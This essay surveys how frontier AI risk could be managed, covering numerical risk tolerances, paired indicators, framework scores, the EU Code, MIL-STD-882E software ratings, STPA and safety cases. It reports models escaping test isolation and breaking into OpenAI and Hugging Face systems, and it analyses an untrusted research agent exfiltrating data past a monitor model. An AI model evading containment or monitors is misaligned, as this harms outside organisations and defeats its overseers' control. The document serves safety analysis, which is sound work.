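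Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces the limit to the 1970s, when there were about four accidents per million flying hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per 10 million hours. The industry chose a target of less than one per 10 million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the target, or one per billion flying hours. The aviation limit is based on an accident record, a decision about how much to improve on it, and a rough assumption about how many failure conditions share the target.

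MIL-STD-882E also pairs severity with probability, but it lets an official with enough authority accept any combination. The FAA's figures work as limits, and a manufacturer that misses one normally has to change the design. They aren't always stricter than the defence ratings, because they apply per flight hour, while the defence probability can be measured over an aircraft's whole life. If an airliner flies 60,000 hours in its life, a catastrophic failure with a probability of exactly one in a billion per hour has a 6 in 100,000 chance of happening in that time. A defence analyst who measured probability over the life of one aircraft would rate it 1D, a Serious risk.

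### From a tolerance to paired indicators

Campos and colleagues divide risk management into four components, beginning with risk identification. A developer starts from published lists of AI risks and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Red teams, people who probe a model for weaknesses, then look for dangers that aren't on any list. For example, a model that learned little about pathogens in training might still help someone make one if it can read a large collection of technical papers during a conversation.

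For the most severe and probable risks, the developer builds a risk model. This describes step by step how a capability could lead to harm and estimates the probability of each step. Nuclear and aviation engineers do this with event trees, which follow an initial event forward to its consequences, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes.

In the second component, risk analysis and evaluation, the developer sets its risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues would prefer the tolerance to combine probability and severity over a period, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability. Their example is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Readers can calculate the long-term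 risk from such a limit, which they could not do from a promise to avoid "severe" harm. Ten years at that limit would carry a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack, and many people would object to that.

Ideally, regulators would set the risk tolerance through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until they do, Campos and colleagues want developers to set their own, consult the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

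The developer then turns the tolerance into two kinds of measurement:

- A **key risk indicator** measures the danger. It is usually a score on a capability test, but it can also be something outside the company, such as the use of language models in cybercrime.
- A **key control indicator** measures the strength of the safeguards, such as how often attackers get past a filter.

The developer sets thresholds for risk indicators and safeguards in pairs, so that when a model reaches a given level of danger, the safeguards must reach a matching level of strength. The risk model links both thresholds to the developer's stated risk tolerance, and fixing any two of the three determines the third. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, development stops until they can. Capability thresholds are still used as one kind of risk indicator, but the developer has to derive them from the stated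 tolerance.

Risk treatment, the third component, covers three kinds of safeguard. Containment controls who can access the model, mostly through information security. Deployment measures, such as filters and checks on users, limit what people can do with it. Assurance processes provide evidence that a model capable of serious harm won't cause it. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated an assurance process with strong guarantees for large language models, so they asked developers for credible plans to create one. Developers must also keep measuring both indicators during training and after release, because new tools can make an old model more dangerous.

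The last component is governance. A named manager owns each risk, and a chief risk officer who owns none of the risks challenges the managers' decisions. The board oversees senior management, and independent auditors check the process. The company also keeps a risk register, similar to the hazard tracking record in MIL-STD-882E, that lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, and its paired indicators.

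Campos and colleagues propose doing most of this before the final training run, for much the same reasons the Frontier Model Forum gave for setting capability thresholds early.

### A pair with illustrative numbers

Campos and colleagues give one fictional example that pairs a test score with a required safeguard. If a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, its developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the chance of damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 per cent a year. They don't show the calculation behind this example. The calculation below uses the same risk tolerance, with a filter as the safeguard, and its other numbers are also invented.

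Suppose criminal groups will make 20 serious attempts a year to use a model for an attack that causes at least $500 million in losses. Security experts estimate the probability that an attempt would succeed with the model's full help, based on the model's score on a hacking test. Multiplying that probability by 20 gives the expected number of successful attacks a year without safeguards. The safeguards must reduce that number to 0.01, which for such small values is practically the same as a 1 per cent chance of a successful attack in a year.

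| Test score (risk indicator) | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Expected attacks a year without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop (control indicator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 60% | 1 in 200 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 80% | 1 in 50 | 0.40 | 97.5% |

If the developer's filters stop only 90 per cent of attempts, it can release the model that scores 60 per cent but not the one that scores 80, because the stronger model would enable 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 attacks a year, or about a 4 per cent chance of an attack each year. The developer can hold the model back until the filters improve, or it can raise its stated tolerance to 4 per cent and defend that in public.

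Filters do nothing once a thief has copied the weights, so theft needs its own pair and a share of the same tolerance. Campos and colleagues compare this tolerance to a budget. If the developer reserves half the budget for theft, the filters on the model that scores 60 per cent must stop 95 per cent of attempts instead of 90.

### How developers' frameworks score

In December 2025, SaferAI published a test of how close developers come to this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) turns the four components into 65 weighted criteria and scores 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

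| Component | Lowest and highest company | Median | Best score on every criterion combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% to 34% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest at 8. Risk analysis and evaluation was the weakest component by most measures, and scores for risk tolerance were especially low. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI specified how large a severe harm would be but gave no acceptable probability, and xAI set a limit of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse but none for loss of control. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum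 success rate for attacks on its filters. Every company scored 10 per cent or less on plans to find previously unknown kinds of risk, and the median score for assurance processes was 6 per cent.

SaferAI graded companies against its own framework, so a developer that rejects numerical limits on principle was bound to lose marks. SaferAI disclosed that it had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a company could do well by committing to a threshold that is far too high, or badly by leaving good internal practice out of its framework. Scores also depend heavily on which evidence is used. AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of company conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave them 20 and 21 per cent.

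The last column of the table is harder to dismiss because it is based on commitments that at least one company had already put in writing. A developer that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The scores are also partly out of date, because Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced with one that relies more on judgement.

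### Comparison with international standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led study by Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion by comparing five developers' frameworks with existing standards instead of scoring them. The standards included general ones for risk management and more specific ones for product safety and medical devices. The study found that the developers' thresholds were only implicitly connected to risk. A reader could not tell whether two thresholds in the same framework represented equally serious dangers, or how developers turned test results into judgements about likelihood.

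Ziosi and colleagues recommended that developers tie each threshold to severity and likelihood, explain why they chose it, and assess risk both before and after adding safeguards. Microsoft already did the last of these. They also found that standards bodies could learn from developers. Some developers use early-warning tests to decide when to investigate further, and some let outsiders attack their safeguards. General standards rarely include these practices. The standards are also often abstract, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its own only every five years.

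In February 2026, the Oxford group followed this with a longer list of unsolved problems, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper separates problems where experts lack a consensus, where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and where companies haven't applied what experts agree on. Several of the problems would remain even if every developer adopted a numerical risk tolerance.

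One unresolved problem is how to add risks together. Five independent risks that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year have a combined chance of almost 5 per cent, but developers mostly assess risks one at a time in their frameworks. It is also unclear how to add deaths to lost privacy, or whether one unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

Assessing models by marginal risk, the risk each adds beyond some baseline, can also hide growth in total risk. If the baseline is the latest model on the market, total risk can climb without any single release looking dangerous. Ten models in a row that each raised the risk by a tenth would leave it 2.6 times as high. A fixed tolerance for total risk would expose this increase. Anthropic's May 2025 policy instead let the company consider weakening its safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous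 model without them.

These publications are less independent than they appear. Campos helped write the October memo, and Papadatos and Murray helped write the February list, so the memo and the list support SaferAI's framework less than agreement from unconnected sources would.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has adopted part of this approach. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is one chapter of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

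Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a signatory to specify acceptance criteria for systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from such models. The signatory must then determine whether its model's risks are acceptable and use that finding to decide whether to continue developing the model, put it on the market or use it. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the signatory must also leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests underestimated it, or users get around the safeguards.

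The Code doesn't require a numerical limit. Signatories may express a risk estimate as a probability range multiplied by a range of damage in euros, or as a single word such as "moderate". Other duties are more definite. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that signatories must estimate when their models might exceed the highest risk tiers. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, adds that they must review their frameworks at least once a year and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before putting that model on the market.

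Those reports go to the AI Office, so outsiders can judge compliance only from what companies publish. Based on that evidence, compliance was still partial in late 2026. In February, Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left out the safety margin. Anthropic had dropped its numerical margin in 2024, and its July 2026 policy sets no numerical limit on how much more likely a catastrophe may become. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra in September, its framework still gave no acceptable probability of severe harm. Both companies signed the Code and have some form of acceptance criteria, but an outsider could not use those criteria to calculate whether a model passes.

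### Whether a limit helps if nobody can measure against it

The Frontier Model Forum argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some of the most severe AI risks, partly because developers have to prepare for capabilities that don't exist yet. From this position, one could reply to Campos and colleagues that a numerical limit adds no safety if nobody can measure a model against it.

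In the invented example, the model that scored 60 per cent needed filters that stop 90 per cent of attempts, assuming 20 attempts a year. With two attempts a year it would need no filters, and with 200 the filters would have to stop 99 per cent. Testing the model can't establish which number of attempts is right, and a company in a hurry could choose the lowest and publish a calculation that looks rigorous. Campos and colleagues concede much of this, writing that current methods can't rigorously demonstrate that a given strength of safeguards keeps risk below the tolerance.

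They answer that developers set a tolerance whether or not they state it. A company that releases a model with certain safeguards has accepted whatever risk remains, and outsiders can't see how much that is. If the company publishes a limit and the assumptions behind it, critics can dispute the 20 attempts, and outsiders can see if the company raises the limit the next year. This argument seems right insofar as the purpose is disclosure, which doesn't depend on an accurate estimate. But it doesn't justify treating a calculated risk of 0.9 per cent as proof that a model is within a 1 per cent limit.

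Proponents also expect the estimates to improve with practice. Papadatos compares AI today with nuclear safety before 1975, when engineers relied on qualitative judgement. He and his colleagues have built nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyberattacks as a first attempt to improve on such judgement. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because nuclear engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, and those parts don't change their behaviour to defeat safeguards.

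Even the FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine how likely each scenario is. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead, so manufacturers still have a fixed standard to meet. The closest equivalent for AI would be a list of mandatory controls for each capability level, the approach that Anthropic gave up for future levels in February 2026.

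## The case for holding AI to existing defence and nuclear standards

Campos and colleagues want each developer to state a limit for its own models. Another view is that most of the important limits already exist. A model that helps to run a power station or choose military targets becomes part of a larger system with safety limits that every other part must meet. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI in defence should meet those limits too.

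### Limits that belong to the system

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety" as systems engineers do, to mean keeping a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. By this definition, a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on what the model is connected to and who relies on it. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against the requirements for its type and have no test for vehicles in general. Likewise, they don't see good results on a set of general puzzles as a reason to trust a model with command and control.

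The limits start from a judgement about how much harm people will accept. Khlaaf and Myers West trace the practice to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the everyday risk that people already tolerate. Such a limit is based on the risk to the people exposed, so it doesn't change when a plant replaces its control software.

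Engineers then work out how reliable each protective function has to be. One common scale has four Safety Integrity Levels, from level 1, where a function may fail 1 to 10 per cent of the times it is needed, to level 4, where it may fail only 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of the time. If a chemical plant's emergency shutdown must meet level 3, which allows at most one failure in 1,000 demands, the same requirement applies when a language model decides when to shut the plant down. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the model meets it, testers would need to run about 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure. The strongest filters in the earlier invented example, which stopped 97.5 per cent of attempts, would only reach level 1. Even that rating overstates their reliability, because attackers look for inputs that a filter misses.

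For safety-critical work, Khlaaf and Myers West reject the proposal to approve an AI system once it performs as well as an average person, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. A model could make fewer mistakes than a human operator but still make one that no operator would make and that nobody is watching for.

They want defence officials to keep their current limits until legislatures, courts and civil society agree on tolerances for AI, including how many deaths are acceptable and in what circumstances. They expect that agreement to take years or even decades.

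### What defence could lose

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers' frameworks assess what a model can do in general instead of what could go wrong in a given use. A model that is useless to a bioweapons team could still mistranslate an intercepted phone call and lead an air force to bomb the wrong house. Khlaaf and Myers West report that the Israeli military has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate calls in Gaza, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic.

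The other Israeli example involves a simpler algorithm that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many civilians were near a target. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children who didn't own one. No test of general ability would have revealed this problem, but an analyst who asked how the tool would be used might well have spotted it.

Khlaaf and Myers West also think developers have borrowed safety engineers' vocabulary without the method behind it. In traditional practice, somebody outside the project sets the limit, and the engineers write a safety case to show that their system meets it. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework also used the safety case to set the limit, so the same people could choose the limit and argue that they had met it. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that an official who reads "safety case" or "red-teaming" in a supplier's documents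 will assume the usual work has been done and approve a system that falls short of military standards. Civilian regulators could then copy the weaker limits, since defence and civilian standards influence each other.

Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to decide how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. The task force chose to evaluate capabilities, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for rapid experiments. The Navy's chief information officer had meanwhile warned that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

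This is good evidence of confusion over terms, but weaker evidence that defence limits have loosened. Task Force Lima's choice of tests doesn't show that any weapons program accepted a higher risk than before. The formal rules have not changed. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E defines software to include commercial off-the-shelf products, so a program that buys a chatbot and connects it to a weapon has to analyse the chatbot like any other component.

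Part of the 2025 argument has also held up poorly. Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed many fears about what models might do as speculative, and wrote that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. Their argument about context doesn't depend on models being weak, though, and if anything it matters more when a model is good enough that people want to put it in charge of things.

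### An early hazard analysis for code-writing models

Khlaaf had already helped to show how hazard analysis could work for a language model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, which she published with four colleagues in 2022, describes a method built at OpenAI for Codex, an early model that turned written instructions into code. Khlaaf and her colleagues looked for technical, social, political and economic hazards that could follow from releasing such a model. To inform the analysis, they also proposed a test of how complex an instruction the model could follow, compared with a human programmer.

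This approach measures capability as one input among several. Suppose tests show that a model that writes code handles short requests well but often misreads long ones. The analyst can ask who is likely to make long requests, whether they would notice an error, and what the code controls. A faulty line might spoil the layout of a web page or cause a hospital pump to deliver too much of a drug. The severity of these outcomes is very different even though the model's ability is the same.

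Khlaaf and Myers West still cite the 2022 work on Codex as a constructive way to connect capability tests with systematic safety thinking. Codex was easier to analyse than later models, however, because it did one broad kind of work.

### How defence engineers rate software

Engineers need a probability for each mishap to use the ordinary risk matrix, but they can rarely determine one for software. The Department of Defense says in MIL-STD-882E that the probability of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Most software is specific to one application, and engineers can't estimate its reliability as they would for a pump or a valve.

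AI developers also lacked a record of failures, and chose to measure capability. Defence engineers instead ask how much control the software has and whether anything could stop a mistake in time. They place each software function in one of five control categories.

| Control category | Role of the software | Protection against its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause harm | Nobody and nothing can reliably detect the problem and step in |
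| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information that an operator must act on immediately | Independent safety mechanisms or the operator have time to step in |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions | Several independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition |
| 4 Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information | The operator doesn't have to act to avoid a mishap |
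| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over such hardware and supplies no information that affects safety | None needed |

The analyst combines the control category with the severity of the worst mishap the software could contribute to, which gives a software criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
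| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how thoroughly the program must examine the software, and how it must record the risk if it doesn't.

| Criticality index | Minimum work | Risk level if the work is missing or incomplete |
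|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

The index sets how much work a program should do to examine its software, not how risky the software is. A program that does all the work for index 1 may find that the software contributes little risk, or it may find faults that need new safeguards, and it records the findings in the hazard tracking record in both cases. A program can't treat software as low-risk merely because nobody has examined it. If the team skips the work, the program manager must either fund it after all or prepare a formal risk assessment so that an official can accept the risk at the level in the last column.

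The analyst also has to reassess existing software when it joins a larger group of systems, because its new connections may let it contribute to mishaps it could not have caused before. This requirement suits AI models, which companies often connect to new tools without changing the model.

### A coding agent at a fuel depot

Suppose a military airfield uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs its own programs, to move fuel between storage tanks. For each transfer, the agent writes a short script that opens valves and starts pumps. A bad script could overfill a tank, and the escaping vapour could ignite and kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic.

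At first the agent works alone. Its scripts run within seconds, and the depot has no separate device to stop a pump when a tank is full. This puts the agent in control category 1, so its criticality index is 1. The program must analyse the agent down to its code and test it in depth, or record its contribution to risk as High.

The depot then requires a person to approve every script. Although someone else now completes each command, the agent doesn't move to category 3, because that category also requires redundant, independent protection against each hazardous condition, and a single approver doesn't provide that. The analyst could justify category 2 if the approver has time to compare each script with separate tank gauges and knows what to do about a bad one. If the approver only reads the agent's own summary, even category 2 is doubtful. For a catastrophic mishap, categories 1 and 2 both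 give an index of 1, so the approval step doesn't reduce the required work.

| Arrangement | Control category | Criticality index | Risk level if the work is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 1 | 1 | High |
| Person checks and approves each script | 2 | 1 | High |
| Person approves; independent gauges and cut-offs also cover every hazardous condition | 3 | 2 | Serious |
| Agent only suggests transfers; operator plans and runs them, with the cut-offs in place | 4 | 3 | Medium |

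A hypothetical example shows why approval alone earns so little credit. If the agent writes 200 scripts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, it will write about 73 dangerous scripts a year. At the human error rates the Air Force assumes at Arnold, the approver would let through about seven a year at worst (1 error in 10) and about one every 14 years at best (1 in 1,000). An approver who has seen hundreds of good scripts in a row is probably closer to the worst case.

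Index 1 poses a further difficulty because nobody can read a neural network's weights and work out what it will do, as an engineer can with the code of an ordinary control program. The depot could instead analyse each script, perhaps with a simple checking program that rejects any command to fill a tank beyond a set level. It could also ask for formal approval to use tasks better suited to neural networks. Otherwise the analysis stays incomplete, and the program manager has to seek acceptance of a High risk. Giving the agent less authority may be the cheapest solution.

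### A government scale of AI hazards

On 17 November 2026, US Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, unveiled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposed applying the nuclear precedent to the models themselves. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a plan, and it doesn't bind anyone. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious bills on frontier AI on 4 December and did not include Kelly's plan.

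Kelly objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. He wants the government to define a common set of hazard levels and the safeguards for each. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set these with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, and federal examiners inside the companies would check that safeguards matched the levels.

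The plan has separate rules for AI in high-risk military and intelligence missions. Kelly wants the armed forces to require documented risk assessments and independent tests before using such a system, as they would for a new weapon. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, gaps in their testing and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented its system could be liable for the resulting harm. Kelly argues that legal protections written for makers of traditional weapons can currently shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have foreseen.

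The military part of *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West want, because it concerns a system with a mission. The hazard scale is further from their position than the nuclear comparison suggests. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread, which it judges mainly by how much radioactive material each one holds, a quantity inspectors can measure. The nearest equivalent for a model is probably its capability, so the agencies would likely end up with capability thresholds. Having the agencies set the same thresholds for every company would be a real improvement on the present arrangement, but they would still have to rely on tests of what a model can do. The nuclear comparison is also limited because a company can put copies of the same model in a toy and a missile, while a nuclear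 facility stays in one place.

Agencies could probably turn existing frameworks into a provisional scale within six months, but they could hardly complete the kind of public deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West have in mind.

### Models whose uses nobody can list

Defence engineers can analyse the fuel depot because they know what the agent is for. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that frontier AI differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. No analyst could list everything people might do with a public chatbot, let alone rate each use.

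Khlaaf and Myers West accept that nobody can assess safety in general, and conclude that officials should assess each safety-critical use separately. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the model, which seems right for defence. If the people running a program can't say what the model will be doing, they have no basis for giving it control of anything dangerous. Separate assessments could take a lot of work. If the armed forces used one model in 40 safety-critical systems and the developer updated it four times a year, engineers would face 160 reassessments a year. But the software method limits the work, because the many uses with no effect on safety would need no safety analysis.

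The approach is much less helpful with a public release. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen isn't adding the chatbot to a system with an established limit, and no program manager is responsible for the result. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime, and that capability evaluations of misuse don't identify hazards in the engineering sense. That is a fair point about definitions, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. A capability threshold addresses that decision, which existing system limits can't settle.

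### Harm before there is a product

A model can also do damage before any customer integrates it into a system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that when the company tested several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which nobody had told them to target. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, dates the breach to July and reports that Anthropic later disclosed similar escapes by its own models.

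An approach that applies only once a model is used in a hospital or a weapon would miss this. MIL-STD-882E would cover it, at least on paper, because its rules on accepting risk also apply to tests. An analyst could have treated the test environment as a system, with the models as software and outside companies among those at risk. That would have been a sensible use of the existing method, which does not require a finished product.

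The analyst would still have had to choose a control category, and the right choice depended on whether the isolation would hold. The models were meant to have no control over anything outside the test, but they were skilled enough to gain it. Engineers can usually tell from an ordinary program's design how much control it has. When a model can find and exploit flaws in its surroundings, they also need to know how well it can hack, so even a hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E would require capability tests.

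## The case for analysing control and building a safety argument

MIL-STD-882E rates software by how much control it has, because engineers can rarely say how likely a program is to fail. Some safety engineers would extend that reasoning to the whole organisation around an AI model. They ask which people and programs should prevent harm, how each could fail to do so, and what evidence shows that they won't. Probabilities can be part of the evidence, but these engineers wouldn't accept a system on a low risk score alone.

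In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They blame requirements that missed a hazard or dealt with it badly. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave a false reading. The software did what its designers intended, but they hadn't dealt properly with the possibility that the sensor would fail. Testing the software against its specification would not have revealed the problem.

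### Finding hazards in who controls what

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding gaps of this kind. It treats an accident as a failure of control, in which somebody or something should have kept the system within safe limits and didn't. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists aviation, cars, railways and defence among the industries that use it. Two engineers at Google applied it part-time for five months to the reliability of a service and found defects that, if fixed in advance, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

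Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot and has to decide whether to release it. The analysts begin by defining losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned won't accept, such as deaths from a weapon made with the chatbot's help. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. Here, the hazard is that the public can get serious help with weapons from the chatbot. The analysts don't estimate how likely a determined attacker is, because a worst-case environment includes one. They then turn the hazard into a safety constraint, which is that the public must not be able to get such help.

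Next, they draw the control structure. This shows each controller, the actions it can take, and the feedback that tells it what is happening.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Approve, delay, restrict or withdraw the release | Evaluators' report; safeguard staff's account of the filters |
| Evaluators | Choose tests and run them on the model | The model's answers |
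| Safeguard staff | Adjust filters, monitor use, suspend accounts | Filter logs, complaints from users |
| Model | Answer, refuse, run a tool | Users' requests, results from tools |

Each controller also has a picture of the thing it controls, which STPA calls a process model, and this picture may be out of date. The drawing can reveal problems before the analysts go any further. In this one, the evaluators get no information from the safeguard staff, so they could keep testing for last year's misuse while users try something new.

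In the third step, the analysts ask how each control action could lead to a hazard. They consider four possibilities: nobody takes the action, somebody takes it when they shouldn't or in the wrong form, it happens at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | Executives don't delay the release after safeguard staff warn that the filters aren't ready |
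| Wrongly given | The model answers a weapons question that it should have refused |
| Badly timed | Evaluators test the model before a last round of training that changes what it can do |
| Wrong duration | Safeguard staff end the extra monitoring after a week, before most users have tried the model's new tools |

At this stage, the analysts ignore how likely each failure is and whether anything already prevents it. If the structure contains 12 control actions, they consider 48 cases, including awkward ones about their own managers that they might not have raised at an open-ended meeting.

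The fourth step is to trace the causes, which STPA calls loss scenarios. The executives might fail to delay the release because the warning never reached them, or because they had an older report that the filters worked. They might also understand the warning but have promised a launch date. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a better filter would not remove any of them.

Something close to the last cause seems to have happened at OpenAI. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed warnings to top executives months before the company's models escaped their tests and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI has since said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported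 problems. The executives were making a decision about test security rather than a release, but the control problem was the same. They already had the feedback and the power to act on it, so another report would probably not have helped.

### Mylius's analysis of an AI research agent

Mylius tried STPA on a scenario from an earlier paper by Korbak and colleagues, which sketched a safety case for an AI company. In the scenario, the company uses an AI agent to write code and run experiments on its confidential research, without knowing whether the agent can be trusted. The safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that checks the agent's work and a person who inspects anything suspicious.

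Mylius identified six kinds of loss and 18 hazards, then mapped how the company's people, models and software control one another. To keep the demonstration manageable, the rest of the analysis covered only one loss, the theft of research, and one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Most control actions were unsafe in several ways. Mylius chose four of these unsafe actions for variety rather than importance and traced one loss scenario for each.

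The causes were both technical and human. In one scenario, the security team detected an attempted theft but was slow to shut the agent down, because the research was urgent and the team lacked the authority to overrule its leaders. In another, a command to clear the agent's memory failed because of a bug, and the system did not check whether the command had worked. In a third, the designers had assumed that the human inspector's judgement would hold up, and nobody else checked the inspector's decisions. The fourth arose because the rules gave the agent more file access than its tasks required.

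A capability test could not have found the first two causes, the slow shutdown and the unconfirmed command, because they would be problems with almost any model. That is a good reason to use STPA alongside such tests. A developer can also use the analysis to find where it needs a capability threshold.

Mylius's results don't show that STPA finds more than a good workshop would. Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so an analyst using almost any careful method could have added to it. The company was also hypothetical, and nobody at a real one confirmed that the control structure was accurate. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and recommends a pilot that would be a fairer comparison. One or two people at an AI company would analyse a single threat, compare their list with the hazards the company already knew about, and record how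 long the work took.

There is some earlier evidence that the method can be used beyond this one scenario. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to the processes organisations use to develop and deploy AI systems. They found that it could detect possible sources of harm at both stages, and wrote a guideline for other analysts that accounts for the opacity and uncertain capabilities of AI systems.

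Developers may object that STPA is slow and subjective. Mylius replies that they can limit the analysis to the losses they care most about and reuse much of it for later models, and that numerical estimates can also be unreliable for unprecedented events. Because STPA divides the work into small, documented tasks, language models could also do more of it. That would save time, but a model that helps to analyse the safeguards on a similar model may overlook the same problems.

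### From the analysis to a safety case

STPA produces a list of ways in which control could fail, and a safety case is an argument that the developer has dealt with them. Its main parts are a claim about safety, an argument for that claim, and evidence for each step of the argument. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers write safety cases and that governments encourage them to. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) stress, much like Khlaaf and Myers West, that a safety case is about a specific use in a defined setting.

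The military fuel depot described earlier could write a short safety case for the coding agent that fills its tanks.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent will not overfill a tank at this depot |
| Argument | A tank overflows only if a pump keeps running when the tank is full. A simple program rejects any script that would fill a tank above 90 per cent, and a separate cut-off stops the pump at 95 per cent |
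| Evidence | A mathematical proof that the program rejects such scripts; tests of the cut-off on each pump; an inspection showing that the agent has no other way to start a pump |

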